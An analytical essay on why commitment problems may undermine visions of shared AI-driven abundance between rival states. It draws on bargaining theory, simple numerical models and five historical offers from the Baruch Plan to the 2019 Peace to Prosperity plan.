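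*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, explains that a rising state often wants to guarantee that it won't exploit its position later, and that its declining rival would like to accept. Both would prefer this to a war, but both know that the guarantee will be worthless once the rising state dominates. So even a leader with entirely generous intentions could provoke an attack.

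States normally enforce promises by threatening to retaliate, but a victim can retaliate only if it still has some power. Fearon notes that after a civil war, a faction that gains control of the state may need to cheat only once to weaken its opponents permanently. A country or company with the only superintelligence could be in the same position.

The economist Daron Acemoglu generalised the point in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). The Coase theorem holds that if people can bargain easily and contracts are enforceable, they will reach an efficient outcome regardless of who holds which rights at the start. Acemoglu argued that this fails in politics because no outside body can enforce a contract against whoever controls the state. A ruler who blocks growth could be offered payments to step aside, but once he has done so, the new government has no reason to keep paying. If he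 stays and promises not to seize the new wealth, nobody can stop him from seizing it. Societies can therefore stay poor even when a bargain would make everyone richer.

Sebastian Galiani, Gustavo Torrens and Maria Lucía Yanguas tested how the ability to make commitments affects group outcomes in a laboratory experiment, *The Political Coase Theorem* (2014). Players reached better outcomes for the group when they had more ways to commit themselves, even when only some players could make commitments and even when doing so meant transferring political power. However, the experimenters could enforce those commitments, while no one would be able to enforce the commitments of a superintelligent winner.

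### What a laggard needs to believe

An invented example illustrates how much trust a promise of abundance requires. A laggard has 0.5 units and sees that its rival is about to gain a decisive lead. If it sabotages the rival's project now, it will end up with 5 units. If it waits, it will end up with 500 if the rival shares as promised and 0.1 if the rival breaks the promise.

With logarithmic utility, the laggard should wait only if the chance that the rival keeps the promise is above (ln 5 − ln 0.1) ÷ (ln 500 − ln 0.1), or 46%. The threshold is this high even though the promise, if kept, would yield 100 times as many units as sabotage. Raising the promise tenfold, to 5,000 units, lowers the threshold only to 36%.

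Making betrayal less harmful helps more than promising the laggard more. If a betrayed laggard could at least keep the 0.5 units it has today, it would need only a 33% chance that the original promise of 500 would be kept. Protecting less than half a unit is worth more to the laggard than a promise of another 4,500. If it could keep 2.5 units, a 13% chance would be enough.

The required confidence also depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value.

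| Utility | Confidence needed, promise of 500 | Confidence needed, promise of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (*c*) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Logarithmic (ln *c*) | 46% | 36% |
| Faster-falling (−1/*c*) | 98% | 98% |

A laggard that values every unit equally will take the gamble on almost any promise. The one whose marginal utility falls faster will refuse unless the promise is nearly certain to be kept, and a bigger promise makes no visible difference. Yet Drexler's argument should work best on this second laggard, because it has almost no use for a larger share of a vast total. It is content with half for the same reason that it greatly fears losing what it has. Abundance can therefore weaken the motive to grab a larger share while barely reducing the motive to sabotage.

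Speed poses a similar difficulty. Drexler's calculation works best if abundance comes in one large jump, but in Powell's model large, rapid shifts in power cause agreement to fail. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that economic shifts of that size and speed are exceedingly rare. That is reassuring about ordinary growth, but a thousandfold expansion within a few years would be an exception. In Powell's model, it would be safe only if the rivals grew at about the same rate.

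### The last scramble

If rivals expect a permanent settlement to reflect each side's strength at the time it is made, strength at that time will matter far more than strength in an ordinary year. This could drive the "last scramble" that *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* warns about.

Another invented model shows how large the effect could be. Two sides have 0.5 units each, and a settlement will permanently divide the coming abundance in proportion to what each has spent on its position beforehand. Both have logarithmic utility for what they have left to live on now and for what they receive later. If the period after the settlement counts as much as the interim, each side does best to spend a third of its resources on position. If it counts ten times as much, each spends 83%. In both cases the two sides spend the same amount, so each still gets half of the abundance.

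The size of the total doesn't change this result. The sides scramble because they expect the settlement to last, and a vision of a final, stable end state encourages that expectation. If half the total is guaranteed to be split equally and only the other half depends on strength, the spending falls from 83% to 71%. Fixing the whole division in advance would end the scramble, but only if both sides believed that whichever side ended up stronger would respect it.

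Deadlines can force a settlement. Fearon describes how the Kennedy Round of trade talks produced its main concessions in 1967, just before the US president's authority to negotiate expired. AI developers have no such date, because nobody knows when a lead will become decisive. A negotiator who holds out for one more concession could miss the chance to reach an agreement before one developer's lead becomes decisive.

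Drexler counts on uncertainty about who would win to restrain both sides. The scramble would be most dangerous if that uncertainty ended and one side expected to lose.

### Drexler's reply

Drexler proposes changing what a stronger party could do to a weaker one, so that the weaker party's safety no longer depends on promises or goodwill. In the laggard example, this means raising the 0.1 units the laggard would keep if betrayed. If it could be sure of keeping 5 or more, it would not need to trust the winner.

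This depends on whether a country can be much richer than others without threatening them. A country nine times as wealthy as yours could spend its money on starships or on an invasion fleet. If you could confirm that it had no fleet, and could defeat one if it appeared, you wouldn't need to worry about the starships.

Drexler draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's 1978 article "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma", which examines when states can protect themselves without frightening each other. A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Jervis thought its severity depended on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether other states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

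| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Most dangerous: states arm for safety, and everyone has to fear the worst | Arming still causes alarm, but both sides can be secure |
| Others can tell them apart | States can recognise an aggressor, but aggression may still pay | Most stable: a state can protect itself and show that it is doing only that |

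In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler claims that advanced AI could move the great powers from the most dangerous of these situations to the most stable. Defensive stability would give defence the advantage, and structured transparency would let each side see what the other had built.

Defensive stability would rely on enormous numbers of weapons and protective systems with built-in limits on what they can do. A short-range interceptor, for example, can destroy an incoming missile but can't reach a foreign city. Defence would also include preventing attacks. Drexler's example is an engineered pandemic. Even if nobody could stop one once it began, AI systems could monitor gene-synthesis machines everywhere and intervene before anyone made the pathogen.

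Structured transparency means revealing agreed facts while keeping other secrets. *Security without dystopia* (Drexler, 2024) describes tools that governments could combine to do this, including redaction, rate limits on access, question filters, and AI that searches for patterns. Suppose two countries agree to prove that neither is assembling an attack force. Software could examine images of every factory and blank out everything except signs of the banned weapons. The inspecting side could ask only a limited number of approved questions each month, so that it couldn't piece together a map of the other's bases. Opening a full record might require temporary permission from several parties. The agreement could also deliberately preserve some uncertainty, such as where each side's submarines are, so that neither side could hope to destroy the other's in a surprise attack.

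Drexler thinks all this is buildable because of what he calls implementation capacity, the ability to design, produce and deploy complex systems at scale. AI that can multiply wealth a thousandfold can also multiply interceptors, sensors and secure software. He complains that strategists assume superintelligence could do almost anything but tacitly assume it couldn't make defence work.

The complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that defence would win. The attacker has superintelligence too, so the outcome depends on which side gains more from it. Drexler offers as a truism that advanced AI, "properly positioned, can thwart anything". Proper positioning could mean sensors in every foreign laboratory, which a rival would have to permit. He acknowledges that so much power to intervene brings dystopian possibilities immediately to mind, and hopes that structured transparency would restrain it.

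### Who builds the defences first

*Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* predicts the order in which the necessary capabilities will arrive, based on how they depend on one another. Software that is mathematically proven secure comes first, because AI is improving quickly at coding and theorem proving. Transparency systems follow, since they need software that both sides can trust. A huge expansion in manufacturing and the ability to deploy new systems at scale come next. Overwhelming numbers of verifiably defensive weapons come last because they need everything else.

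If he is right, there will be a period when each side can manufacture weapons on a vast scale and neither has adequate defences against them. The inspection tools should exist before the factories do, which helps, but governments may not have agreed to use them by then.

A completed defence may also be a threat, because a state that could stop every missile could attack without fear of retaliation. This is why the leaders at the 1986 Reykjavik summit could split over a missile shield even while they discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. If one side was about to finish its defences years before the other, the shift in power could easily exceed Powell's 25 points. The slower side would then have a reason to strike before the shield was ready, even if the builder meant it only for protection.

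The two sides would therefore have to build their defences in step, and agreeing on a pace would reopen the argument about terms. A leader might be asked to slow its own defences, or to give its rival designs that could also be useful for attack. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, this whole family of visions assumes that nobody gains a decisive advantage before the tools for coordination are in place.

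Drexler proposes starting with steps that require little sacrifice, such as joint work on methods of verification and safety standards. A model Powell discusses gives some support for this gradual approach. In it, each concession makes the other side slightly stronger and leads to another demand. As long as each step shifts power only slightly, the conceding state prefers to concede again rather than fight early. War comes when a single step shifts power sharply. Small steps towards shared defences could therefore be safe where one large exchange would not be, though in that model the peace lasts because one side keeps conceding.

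### What verification can show

Fearon's account of Cold War arms control suggests verification can make serious talks possible. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory because it didn't believe American promises not to use them for spying. Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman, "You can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese." Talks on banning all nuclear tests stalled for years over how many inspections to allow and how to conduct them. In 1963 the two sides settled for banning only the tests each could detect from a distance. Later, satellites that could count missile sites made the 1972 arms agreements possible.

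Structured transparency aims to let inspectors check what they need to without seeing a rival's other secrets. *Defense-favoured coordination*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar hope. If AI systems were secure enough, rivals could show them sensitive information and let them report only what both sides had agreed to share. Each government would still have to believe that the other hadn't tampered with the AI system. A mathematical proof could establish that the system's software meets its specification, but not that the specification covers every danger or that nobody has altered the chips the software runs on.

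Much of what matters about AI is also harder to see than a missile site. A trained model is a file that someone can copy, and a data centre looks the same from orbit whether people are using it to design vaccines or pathogens. Drexler lists what a rival has secretly developed or stolen among the uncertainties. He cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that was inside critical American infrastructure for years before anyone discovered it in 2023. These examples support his case that nobody can be sure of winning, but they also weaken his hope that each side could be confident of the other's restraint.

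Better information doesn't always calm a dispute. Once the superpowers could monitor each other by satellite, their main arguments shifted to which missiles would count and who would back down. Powell gives an example from 1939, when Britain became more willing to fight as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. Verification can reassure a government if its rival would be content with half, but it may also show that the rival wants everything.

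Inspections also take time to negotiate. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write that AI laboratories can now change global security faster than states and international bodies can design rules. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June of an arms control agreement on AI. Drexler expects AI to speed up the design of inspection systems too, but under his plan two governments must still approve them.

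### If attack stays cheaper than defence

Recent wars give some reason to doubt that defence will get cheaper. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College, cites counts of about 2,800 Russian Lancet drone strikes by mid-2024. The drones cost $30,000 to $35,000 each, and the equipment they destroyed was often worth millions.

Such figures don't prove that attack has the advantage in Jervis's sense, which is that taking territory is easier than holding it. A cheap drone can wreck an advancing tank as easily as a defending one, so it may favour the defender. But a laggard in an AI race would only need to damage data centres, not take territory, and data centres are large, expensive and unable to move.

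Easy sabotage could even help the laggard trust the leader's promise to share. If the laggard could still wreck the leader's data centres after the leader had won, the leader would have a reason to keep sharing. Peace would then rest on mutual vulnerability, as with nuclear weapons. The *Framework for a Hypercapable World* says in a footnote that deterrence has kept the nuclear powers stable, but calls it fragile and liable to fail catastrophically.

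Under Powell's condition for first strikes, if war destroys a fifth of the total value at stake, peace breaks down once a patient state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher if it strikes first than if it is struck first. If retaliation would always destroy at least half, no advantage from surprise is large enough to break the peace. The laggard's ability to retaliate therefore has to survive the leader's first strike, and a superintelligent leader would be looking for ways to prevent that.

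## Five historical offers of a shared future

Laggards had to weigh promises like these long before AI. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up and share peaceful atomic energy with the world. Four later offers, the last in 2019, also asked rivals to look past a conflict to a better future. For each offer, the record shows fairly well what end state was proposed, who accepted it, what the parties disputed about the interim, and what they did differently afterwards. How the parties' behavior changed helps show whether the visions changed leaders' interests or mostly hid the dispute.

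### The Baruch Plan, 1946

After the Second World War, many people expected atomic energy to bring cheap electricity and new medicines as well as bombs. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written for the US State Department in March 1946 by consultants including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed a way to get the benefits without the weapons. An international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, and countries would receive fuel for peaceful reactors.

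The consultants wanted to spread the plants across several countries, so that no one country would hold them all if the scheme collapsed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history written with AI in mind, explains that the aim was to make joining less frightening. Like Drexler's proposal, spreading the plants was meant to limit what a betrayed country could lose.

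Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had put in charge of the negotiations, presented a tougher version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he promised "the fairer, better, surer life we crave". Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with his own plan.

| | Baruch Plan | Soviet counter-proposal |
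|---|---|---|
| First step | Create the authority and survey the world's uranium | Sign a treaty banning atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Destroyed once controls are working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Dangerous plants | Owned or managed by the authority | No international ownership |
| Inspection | Built into the authority's work from the start | Left to a committee to work out |
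| Punishment for cheating | Immediate, with no veto | Set by each country's own laws, with the Security Council veto intact |

Both governments said they wanted atomic energy without atomic weapons, and nobody on the Commission argued for a different goal. A cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), records that Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico spoke in favour of the American approach, though Britain warned that it would require great mutual confidence.

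The two sides disagreed about who would be exposed first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have to reveal its uranium deposits before the United States gave up any bombs. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets held only two cards, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium. Washington, he said, wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Gromyko's plan had the opposite fault, because the United States would lose its bombs before anyone had built a system to detect cheating.

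Sharing the benefits of atomic energy could shorten the time a country needed to build a bomb. Baruch thought a country starting from nothing might need several years. But once the authority had built peaceful plants around the world, a government that seized one could have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted punishment to be quick and not subject to a veto. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to a history from OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office.

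The gap on inspection narrowed during the year. In the summer Gromyko called the importance of inspection greatly exaggerated, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. In October one of the Soviet delegation's scientific advisers warned Moscow that the Soviet side appeared to oppose verification altogether. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then proposed adding permanent international inspection to the Soviet position, and Stalin approved the proposal on 9 November. David Holloway recounts the decision in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using cables from Stalin's files.

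Before the Commission voted on 30 December, Gromyko had agreed that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote. Kihss (1946) reported in the *New York Herald Tribune* article *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement left. Ten countries voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it.

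In the negotiations over nuclear disarmament, the veto probably mattered less than either side claimed. If a great power cheated, the only real penalty was the threat of war, and other countries could threaten war whatever the Security Council decided. The American text also let the Commission decide when each stage was complete, as Gromyko reported in his *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946). The Soviet Union could count on only one vote besides its own on the Commission, so this may have worried it at least as much as losing the veto.

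There is also good reason to doubt that either government meant to accept a deal. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by mid-1946 the US administration had lost whatever hope it had of a deal, and that both sides then negotiated largely for propaganda. The Soviet shift on inspection may have been an attempt to win the public argument.

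Neither weapons programme slowed down during the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. This surprised most American planners. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, had thought the Soviets lacked both the uranium and the industry to catch up quickly. In 1946 many American officials were confident of their lead and felt none of the uncertainty that Drexler counts on to restrain rivals. The Soviet test showed that their confidence was mistaken, but it came three years too late to help the negotiations.

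Zaidi and Dafoe think better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. They suggest success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military power or leaders far more worried about an arms race.

### Atoms for Peace, 1953

Seven years later, the United States tried offering the benefits first. In *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) told the UN General Assembly that governments should contribute uranium and other nuclear material from their stockpiles to an international agency. The agency would use the material in farming and medicine, and to provide "abundant electrical energy in the power-starved areas of the world". Dario Amodei has cited the speech as a model for sharing the benefits of AI.

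Eisenhower deliberately left out the hardest part of the interim, which was inspecting and limiting weapons. He called it a "great virtue" of his proposal that countries could start without the suspicions that any worldwide inspection system would arouse. He hoped the contributions would eventually begin to shrink the stockpiles, but he proposed no limit on weapons and no schedule.

Almost everyone accepted this offer in the end. Molotov objected in 1954 that peaceful reactors would also produce material for bombs, but the Soviet Union joined the International Atomic Energy Agency when it was founded in 1957. Joining required very little of a superpower, which could give the agency a small amount of uranium and keep building as many bombs as it liked. Less than six weeks before the speech, Eisenhower had approved a national security policy that treated nuclear weapons as being as available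 for use in war as other munitions. The number of warheads grew from more than 100 in 1949 to more than 10,000 by 1959, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, and the large transfer of bomb material to the agency never happened.

Countries did share more nuclear technology, training foreign scientists and exporting reactors on a large scale. Some of this help may have spread the weapons it was supposed to make less attractive. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received peaceful help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to get the bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Fuhrmann found that even apparently harmless help, such as training scientists, raised the risk. India, one of his two case studies, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a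 research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

The causation behind a correlation like this could partly run the other way, since a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to sign civilian agreements. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) replied to Fuhrmann in the same journal with *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. Matthew Kroenig's book that year focused on the much narrower category of "sensitive" assistance, such as help with enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

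Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, asked instead whether countries that build power reactors go on to seek weapons. He counted 28 countries that had power reactors, finished or unfinished, and never pursued a bomb. Of the 17 countries that did pursue one between 1954 and 2009, only five had started an energy programme first, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running. Historians disagree about whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb.

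The results of Miller's simplest comparisons depend on what counts as an energy programme. Countries with a working power reactor were slightly less likely than others to start a weapons programme in a given year. Countries with a reactor either working or under construction were more than twice as likely as others to do so, although the difference fell just short of conventional statistical significance. After further analysis, he concluded that energy programmes had not made countries significantly more likely to seek weapons.

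Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measured different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Miller doesn't deny that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, but he argues that they also draw the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and make sanctions more painful. When he wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of power reactor. A government that depended on imported fuel could lose its supply in any year if its suppliers lost confidence in it.

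Miller's argument suggests that shared benefits can restrain a country without changing what its leaders want, provided the benefits are ongoing and someone else can cut them off. A country that received everything at once, or learned to make its own fuel, would be much harder to restrain. The restraint also applied mainly to countries without nuclear weapons. Nobody could cut off the superpowers, and their arms race continued.

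The agency became more useful than Eisenhower's limited proposal might suggest. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave the agency's inspectors the job of checking that countries without nuclear weapons were not secretly making them. Eisenhower's plan had avoided the argument over inspection, yet it created an institution that could later carry out inspections. But this required a second bargain, 15 years after the speech, with explicit rules about which countries could have nuclear weapons.

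### Reykjavik, 1986

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed a future of safety rather than wealth when they met in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. Gorbachev had proposed in January that the world abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. At the meeting, they talked about halving their long-range nuclear weapons within five years and eliminating much or all of the rest in the next five. According to the American notes, Reagan said he would be fine with getting rid of all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev replied that they could do it.

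The meeting failed over what each side could test in the meantime. Reagan wanted to develop a shield against missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which would rely partly on weapons in space. Gorbachev insisted that both countries keep tests of space-based defences inside the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused. He saw the shield as insurance against cheating after the missiles were gone, whereas Gorbachev feared that it would free the United States to attack.

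Reagan offered to share the missile shield once it worked. Gorbachev said he couldn't take the offer seriously because the United States wouldn't even share dairy equipment. This was a commitment problem because, even if Reagan was sincere, he couldn't bind whoever was president when the shield was ready.

Support for the end state was also narrower than the conversation implied. Reagan had not consulted his military chiefs about eliminating ballistic missiles within ten years, and they later objected. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, was appalled, because Western Europe relied on American nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies. If the two leaders had signed an agreement in Reykjavik, they might have had serious trouble carrying it out.

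But in February 1987 Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on medium-range missiles depend on limits to the shield, and in December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each let the other's inspectors live beside one of its missile plants to check what left it.

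Reykjavik probably helped, because the leaders had already worked out much of the deal on medium-range missiles there, and the Soviet side had accepted inspections on its own territory. Each leader had also seen how far the other was willing to go, which is roughly the kind of mutual knowledge Drexler wants.

But the vision was only one cause among several. Reagan had proposed scrapping medium-range missiles in 1981, long before the abolition talks in Iceland. Gorbachev needed to reduce military spending. Soviet scientists, including the physicist Andrei Sakharov, argued that the shield would not work well enough to justify delaying disarmament. Once Moscow feared the shield less, the dispute over the interim became easier to set aside, and this had little to do with the appeal of a world without nuclear weapons.

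The treaty was also far smaller than the vision, covering only around 4% of the two countries' nuclear weapons. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. Even so, it achieved more between the superpowers than either of the first two offers. This suggests that an ambitious shared goal can help produce a modest agreement if someone is willing to separate the terms both sides can check from the disputes they can't settle.

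### The Mont Fleur scenarios, 1991 to 1992

In the South African case, people spent most of their time imagining the transition. After the government released Nelson Mandela in 1990, almost everyone expected white minority rule to end, but nobody knew how it would end or what kind of economy would follow. Pieter le Roux, an economist at the University of the Western Cape, brought together 22 South Africans from the left, business, universities and the political establishment. Adam Kahane, a scenario planner from the oil company Shell, guided the discussions.

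The group held three workshops of three days each at Mont Fleur, a conference centre near Cape Town. Its members did not negotiate or represent their organisations officially. Kahane asked them to describe what could happen rather than what they wanted to happen, a rule that let political opponents work on a story together without conceding anything. They began with about 30 stories, narrowed these to nine and finally chose four:

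- **Ostrich:** the white government avoids a real settlement, and the conflict gets worse.
- **Lame Duck:** the parties reach a settlement, but the transition drags on under a government too constrained to act, and investors stay away.
- **Icarus:** a popular new government spends far more than it can afford, and the economy crashes after a few good years.
- **Flight of the Flamingos:** the country takes off slowly, with an inclusive government, careful budgets and steady growth.

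Flamingos was the shared future on offer, and it was modest. The other three were warnings to people on different sides. Ostrich was uncomfortable for the government, and Icarus for members of the African National Congress (ANC) who wanted rapid public spending. The group published the stories in a newspaper supplement in 1992 and presented them to dozens of organisations. President F. W. de Klerk reportedly replied that he was not an ostrich.

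The argument that Mont Fleur changed economic policy rests mainly on two participants. Trevor Manuel, then an ANC economist, became finance minister in 1996 and introduced a programme that aimed to cut the budget deficit to 3% of national output. Tito Mboweni became head of the central bank in 1999 and assured the audience at his inauguration that South Africa would not be Icarus. Manuel later told an interviewer that there was no straight line from Mont Fleur to the government's policy, but that a fair amount of it went back to those meetings. He said he had internalised the scenarios.

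This is reasonable evidence that people who later had power remembered the stories, but much weaker evidence that the stories changed what they did. Manuel and Mboweni were recalling the workshops years later, and much of the published account comes from people who organised them or work in the scenario business. Nobody can compare the two men with similar ministers who missed the workshops.

Other pressures pushed the ANC in the same direction. The Soviet Union had just collapsed, and foreign investors were wary of a party with communist allies. In 1993 South Africa's transitional authorities promised the International Monetary Fund that they would control the deficit in return for an $850 million loan. Businesses had been promoting their own scenarios since the 1980s. The political economist Patrick Bond, a critic from the left, treats Mont Fleur as part of a broader effort by elites to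 draw the ANC away from redistribution. If he is right, the workshops did influence policy, but the agreement they produced left out many of the poor South Africans it would affect.

The scenarios did not settle who would hold power either. In June 1992, weeks before the supplement appeared, the ANC broke off talks with the government after a massacre in the township of Boipatong. The breakthrough came partly from Joe Slovo, a communist leader who later that year proposed "sunset clauses" offering compulsory power-sharing for a fixed number of years and protection for white civil servants. The parties wrote a version of this into the interim constitution of 1993. This gave white officials written guarantees for the years in which they would be losing control, so they did not have to rely on the flamingo scenario.

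### Peace to Prosperity, 2019

In June 2019 the White House published *Peace to Prosperity*, the economic half of a plan for the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. It proposed $50 billion of investment over ten years, only about a quarter of it in grants. Almost $28 billion would go to the West Bank and Gaza, or roughly $560 per person a year for about five million Palestinians, and the rest would go to Egypt, Jordan and Lebanon. The plan aimed to more than double Palestinian output, create a million jobs and halve poverty.

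The plan left the political terms for later, including borders, Jerusalem, Israeli settlements, the fate of refugees and whether there would be a Palestinian state. The White House presented it in Bahrain at a conference supported by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Palestinian leadership refused to attend, and the White House then decided not to invite Israeli government officials.

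Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law and adviser, had some reason for starting with the economy. Decades of talks that began with politics had failed, and he thought people might compromise more readily if they could see what peace would bring. He told the conference that Palestinian prosperity was impossible without a fair political solution, but that agreement on an economic path had to come first. The Palestinians could also have attended without signing anything, and by staying away they lost a chance to criticise the plan in front of the governments that might pay for it.

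Palestinian leaders saw this order as a trap. President Mahmoud Abbas said that his people needed the money but that a political solution had to come first. His government feared that discussing a price would imply its national claims were for sale. It also no longer trusted the United States as a mediator. In the previous two years the United States had recognised Jerusalem as Israel's capital, moved its embassy there, ended most aid to the Palestinians and closed their diplomatic mission in Washington.

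They also had an economic objection. Israel controlled the borders and most of the movement of goods, and it had full control of about 60% of the West Bank. The World Bank had estimated in 2013 that letting Palestinian businesses use that area could raise output by as much as 35%. New factories and roads would be worth much less if another government could decide what passed through them. Prosperity therefore depended partly on who had control in the interim, so investors could not simply deliver it while diplomats postponed that question.

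The political half, published in January 2020, confirmed many of these fears. It would have let Israel annex roughly 30% of the West Bank, including its settlements there, and offered the Palestinians a state with limited control over its own security and borders. Abbas rejected it, and the investment programme never began. The refusal also fits what Ginges and colleagues found about sacred values, but the Palestinians' practical objections are enough to explain it.

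Some governments did change their behaviour. In September 2020 the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain signed agreements to establish normal relations with Israel. Both could expect gains in trade and security, and neither was giving up land or a claim to statehood. In return, the Emirates also got Israel to suspend its planned annexation. Governments with little at stake in the central dispute found a shared economic future easiest to accept.

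### What five chosen cases can show

These cases show that rivals can endorse the same end state and still fail to agree on how to reach it, but they are not a random sample, so they can't show how often this happens. A different selection could look more encouraging. The European Coal and Steel Community, for instance, founded in 1951, promised shared prosperity and put French and West German coal and steel under a common authority from the start. It succeeded, though both countries also had American protection and West Germany was still partly occupied.

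The five offers are not fully independent either, since the first three involve the same two superpowers and the same technology. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even their detailed history is a single observation, and that one large shock could have changed the result. They recommend studying how people formed beliefs and made decisions rather than treating the outcome as the main evidence. By that standard, Wallace's complaint about the two cards and Gorbachev's remark about dairy equipment are more informative than the number of failures.

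None of the cases properly tests Drexler's claim about a thousandfold expansion. The largest explicit promise of growth was slightly more than a doubling in ten years, and the Baruch Plan and Reykjavik were mainly about avoiding destruction. The cases also provide little evidence about what happens when both sides sincerely believe in a shared future. Stalin almost certainly never accepted the one offered to him in 1946, and the Palestinian leadership had not agreed to the terms of the one offered to it in 2019. The belief looks most genuine at Reykjavik, and the two sides reached a partial agreement within 14 months of that summit.

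AI also differs from nuclear technology in ways that could make coordination easier or harder. Zaidi and Dafoe note that private companies are doing most of the development and AI is already in wide commercial use. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate, but nobody knows of a similar limit for AI. However, Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know more about each other than the superpowers did in 1946, and that their interests are less completely opposed. RAND has also examined the internet, encryption and genetic engineering for lessons about governing AI.

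*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear historical example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The 1987 treaty fits this pattern, because both superpowers kept thousands of nuclear weapons on submarines, aircraft and long-range missiles that could reach many of the same targets. A government that gave up a lead in superintelligence might have no comparable substitute.

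## What AI leaders and governments have promised and done since 2024

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written one of the AI industry's most detailed visions of abundance and, later, one of its most prominent calls to slow down. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) describes the five to ten years after the arrival of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies. He thinks it could defeat most diseases, and in his most hopeful scenario the economies of poor countries grow by 20% a year.

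At that rate, an economy grows about sixfold in a decade. This would transform a poor country but falls far short of Drexler's thousandfold expansion. In Drexler's two-party model with logarithmic utility, a grab would still be worthwhile for a party whose chance of success was above 75% with a sixfold total, or above 92% with a thousandfold total.

Amodei says he had mostly avoided writing about AI's benefits because market forces will deliver many of them anyway, whereas people's choices can change the risks. He also thinks a company that praises its future product can sound like a propagandist. He dislikes AI leaders who sound like prophets, and he thinks a science-fiction tone makes people take the claims less seriously. He wrote the essay because he thinks fear is not enough to motivate people. They also need a "positive-sum outcome where everyone is better off", which could persuade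 them to rise above their squabbles.

That is close to Drexler's hope, but it is in tension with Amodei's first reason for caution. If market forces will deliver the benefits anyway, a government doesn't need its rival's cooperation to get them. Amodei acknowledges that the risks could "derail everything", so his case for cooperation depends at least as much on the dangers as on the abundance.

### An offer to share, after winning

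Amodei doesn't expect abundance to bring peace by itself. He wants a coalition of democracies, which he calls an "entente", to gain a lead in AI by scaling up quickly, securing its supply chain and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to achieve military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for supporting its strategy, until even its worst adversaries would do better to stop competing and accept the same deal. Amodei likens this offer to Atoms for Peace.

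The same vision therefore gives rivals a reason to cooperate and democracies a reason to hurry, because democracies have to be ahead before they can make the offer. Drexler wants rivals to agree while neither knows who would win. Amodei's offer would be most tempting once the winner was clear, but by then the losing side could not punish the coalition for breaking its promise.

The terms also go beyond restraint. Drexler looked for policies that the Communist Party of China could accept, whereas one purpose of Amodei's coalition is to promote democracy. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) describes what this might involve. Beijing would get advanced AI services only if it ended its aggression towards Taiwan, Japan, India and others in the region. The democracies would then use AI to defeat Chinese censorship, helping citizens build a movement strong enough to win democratic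 reforms. Many Chinese people might be better off, but the officials deciding whether to accept the offer could expect to lose power.

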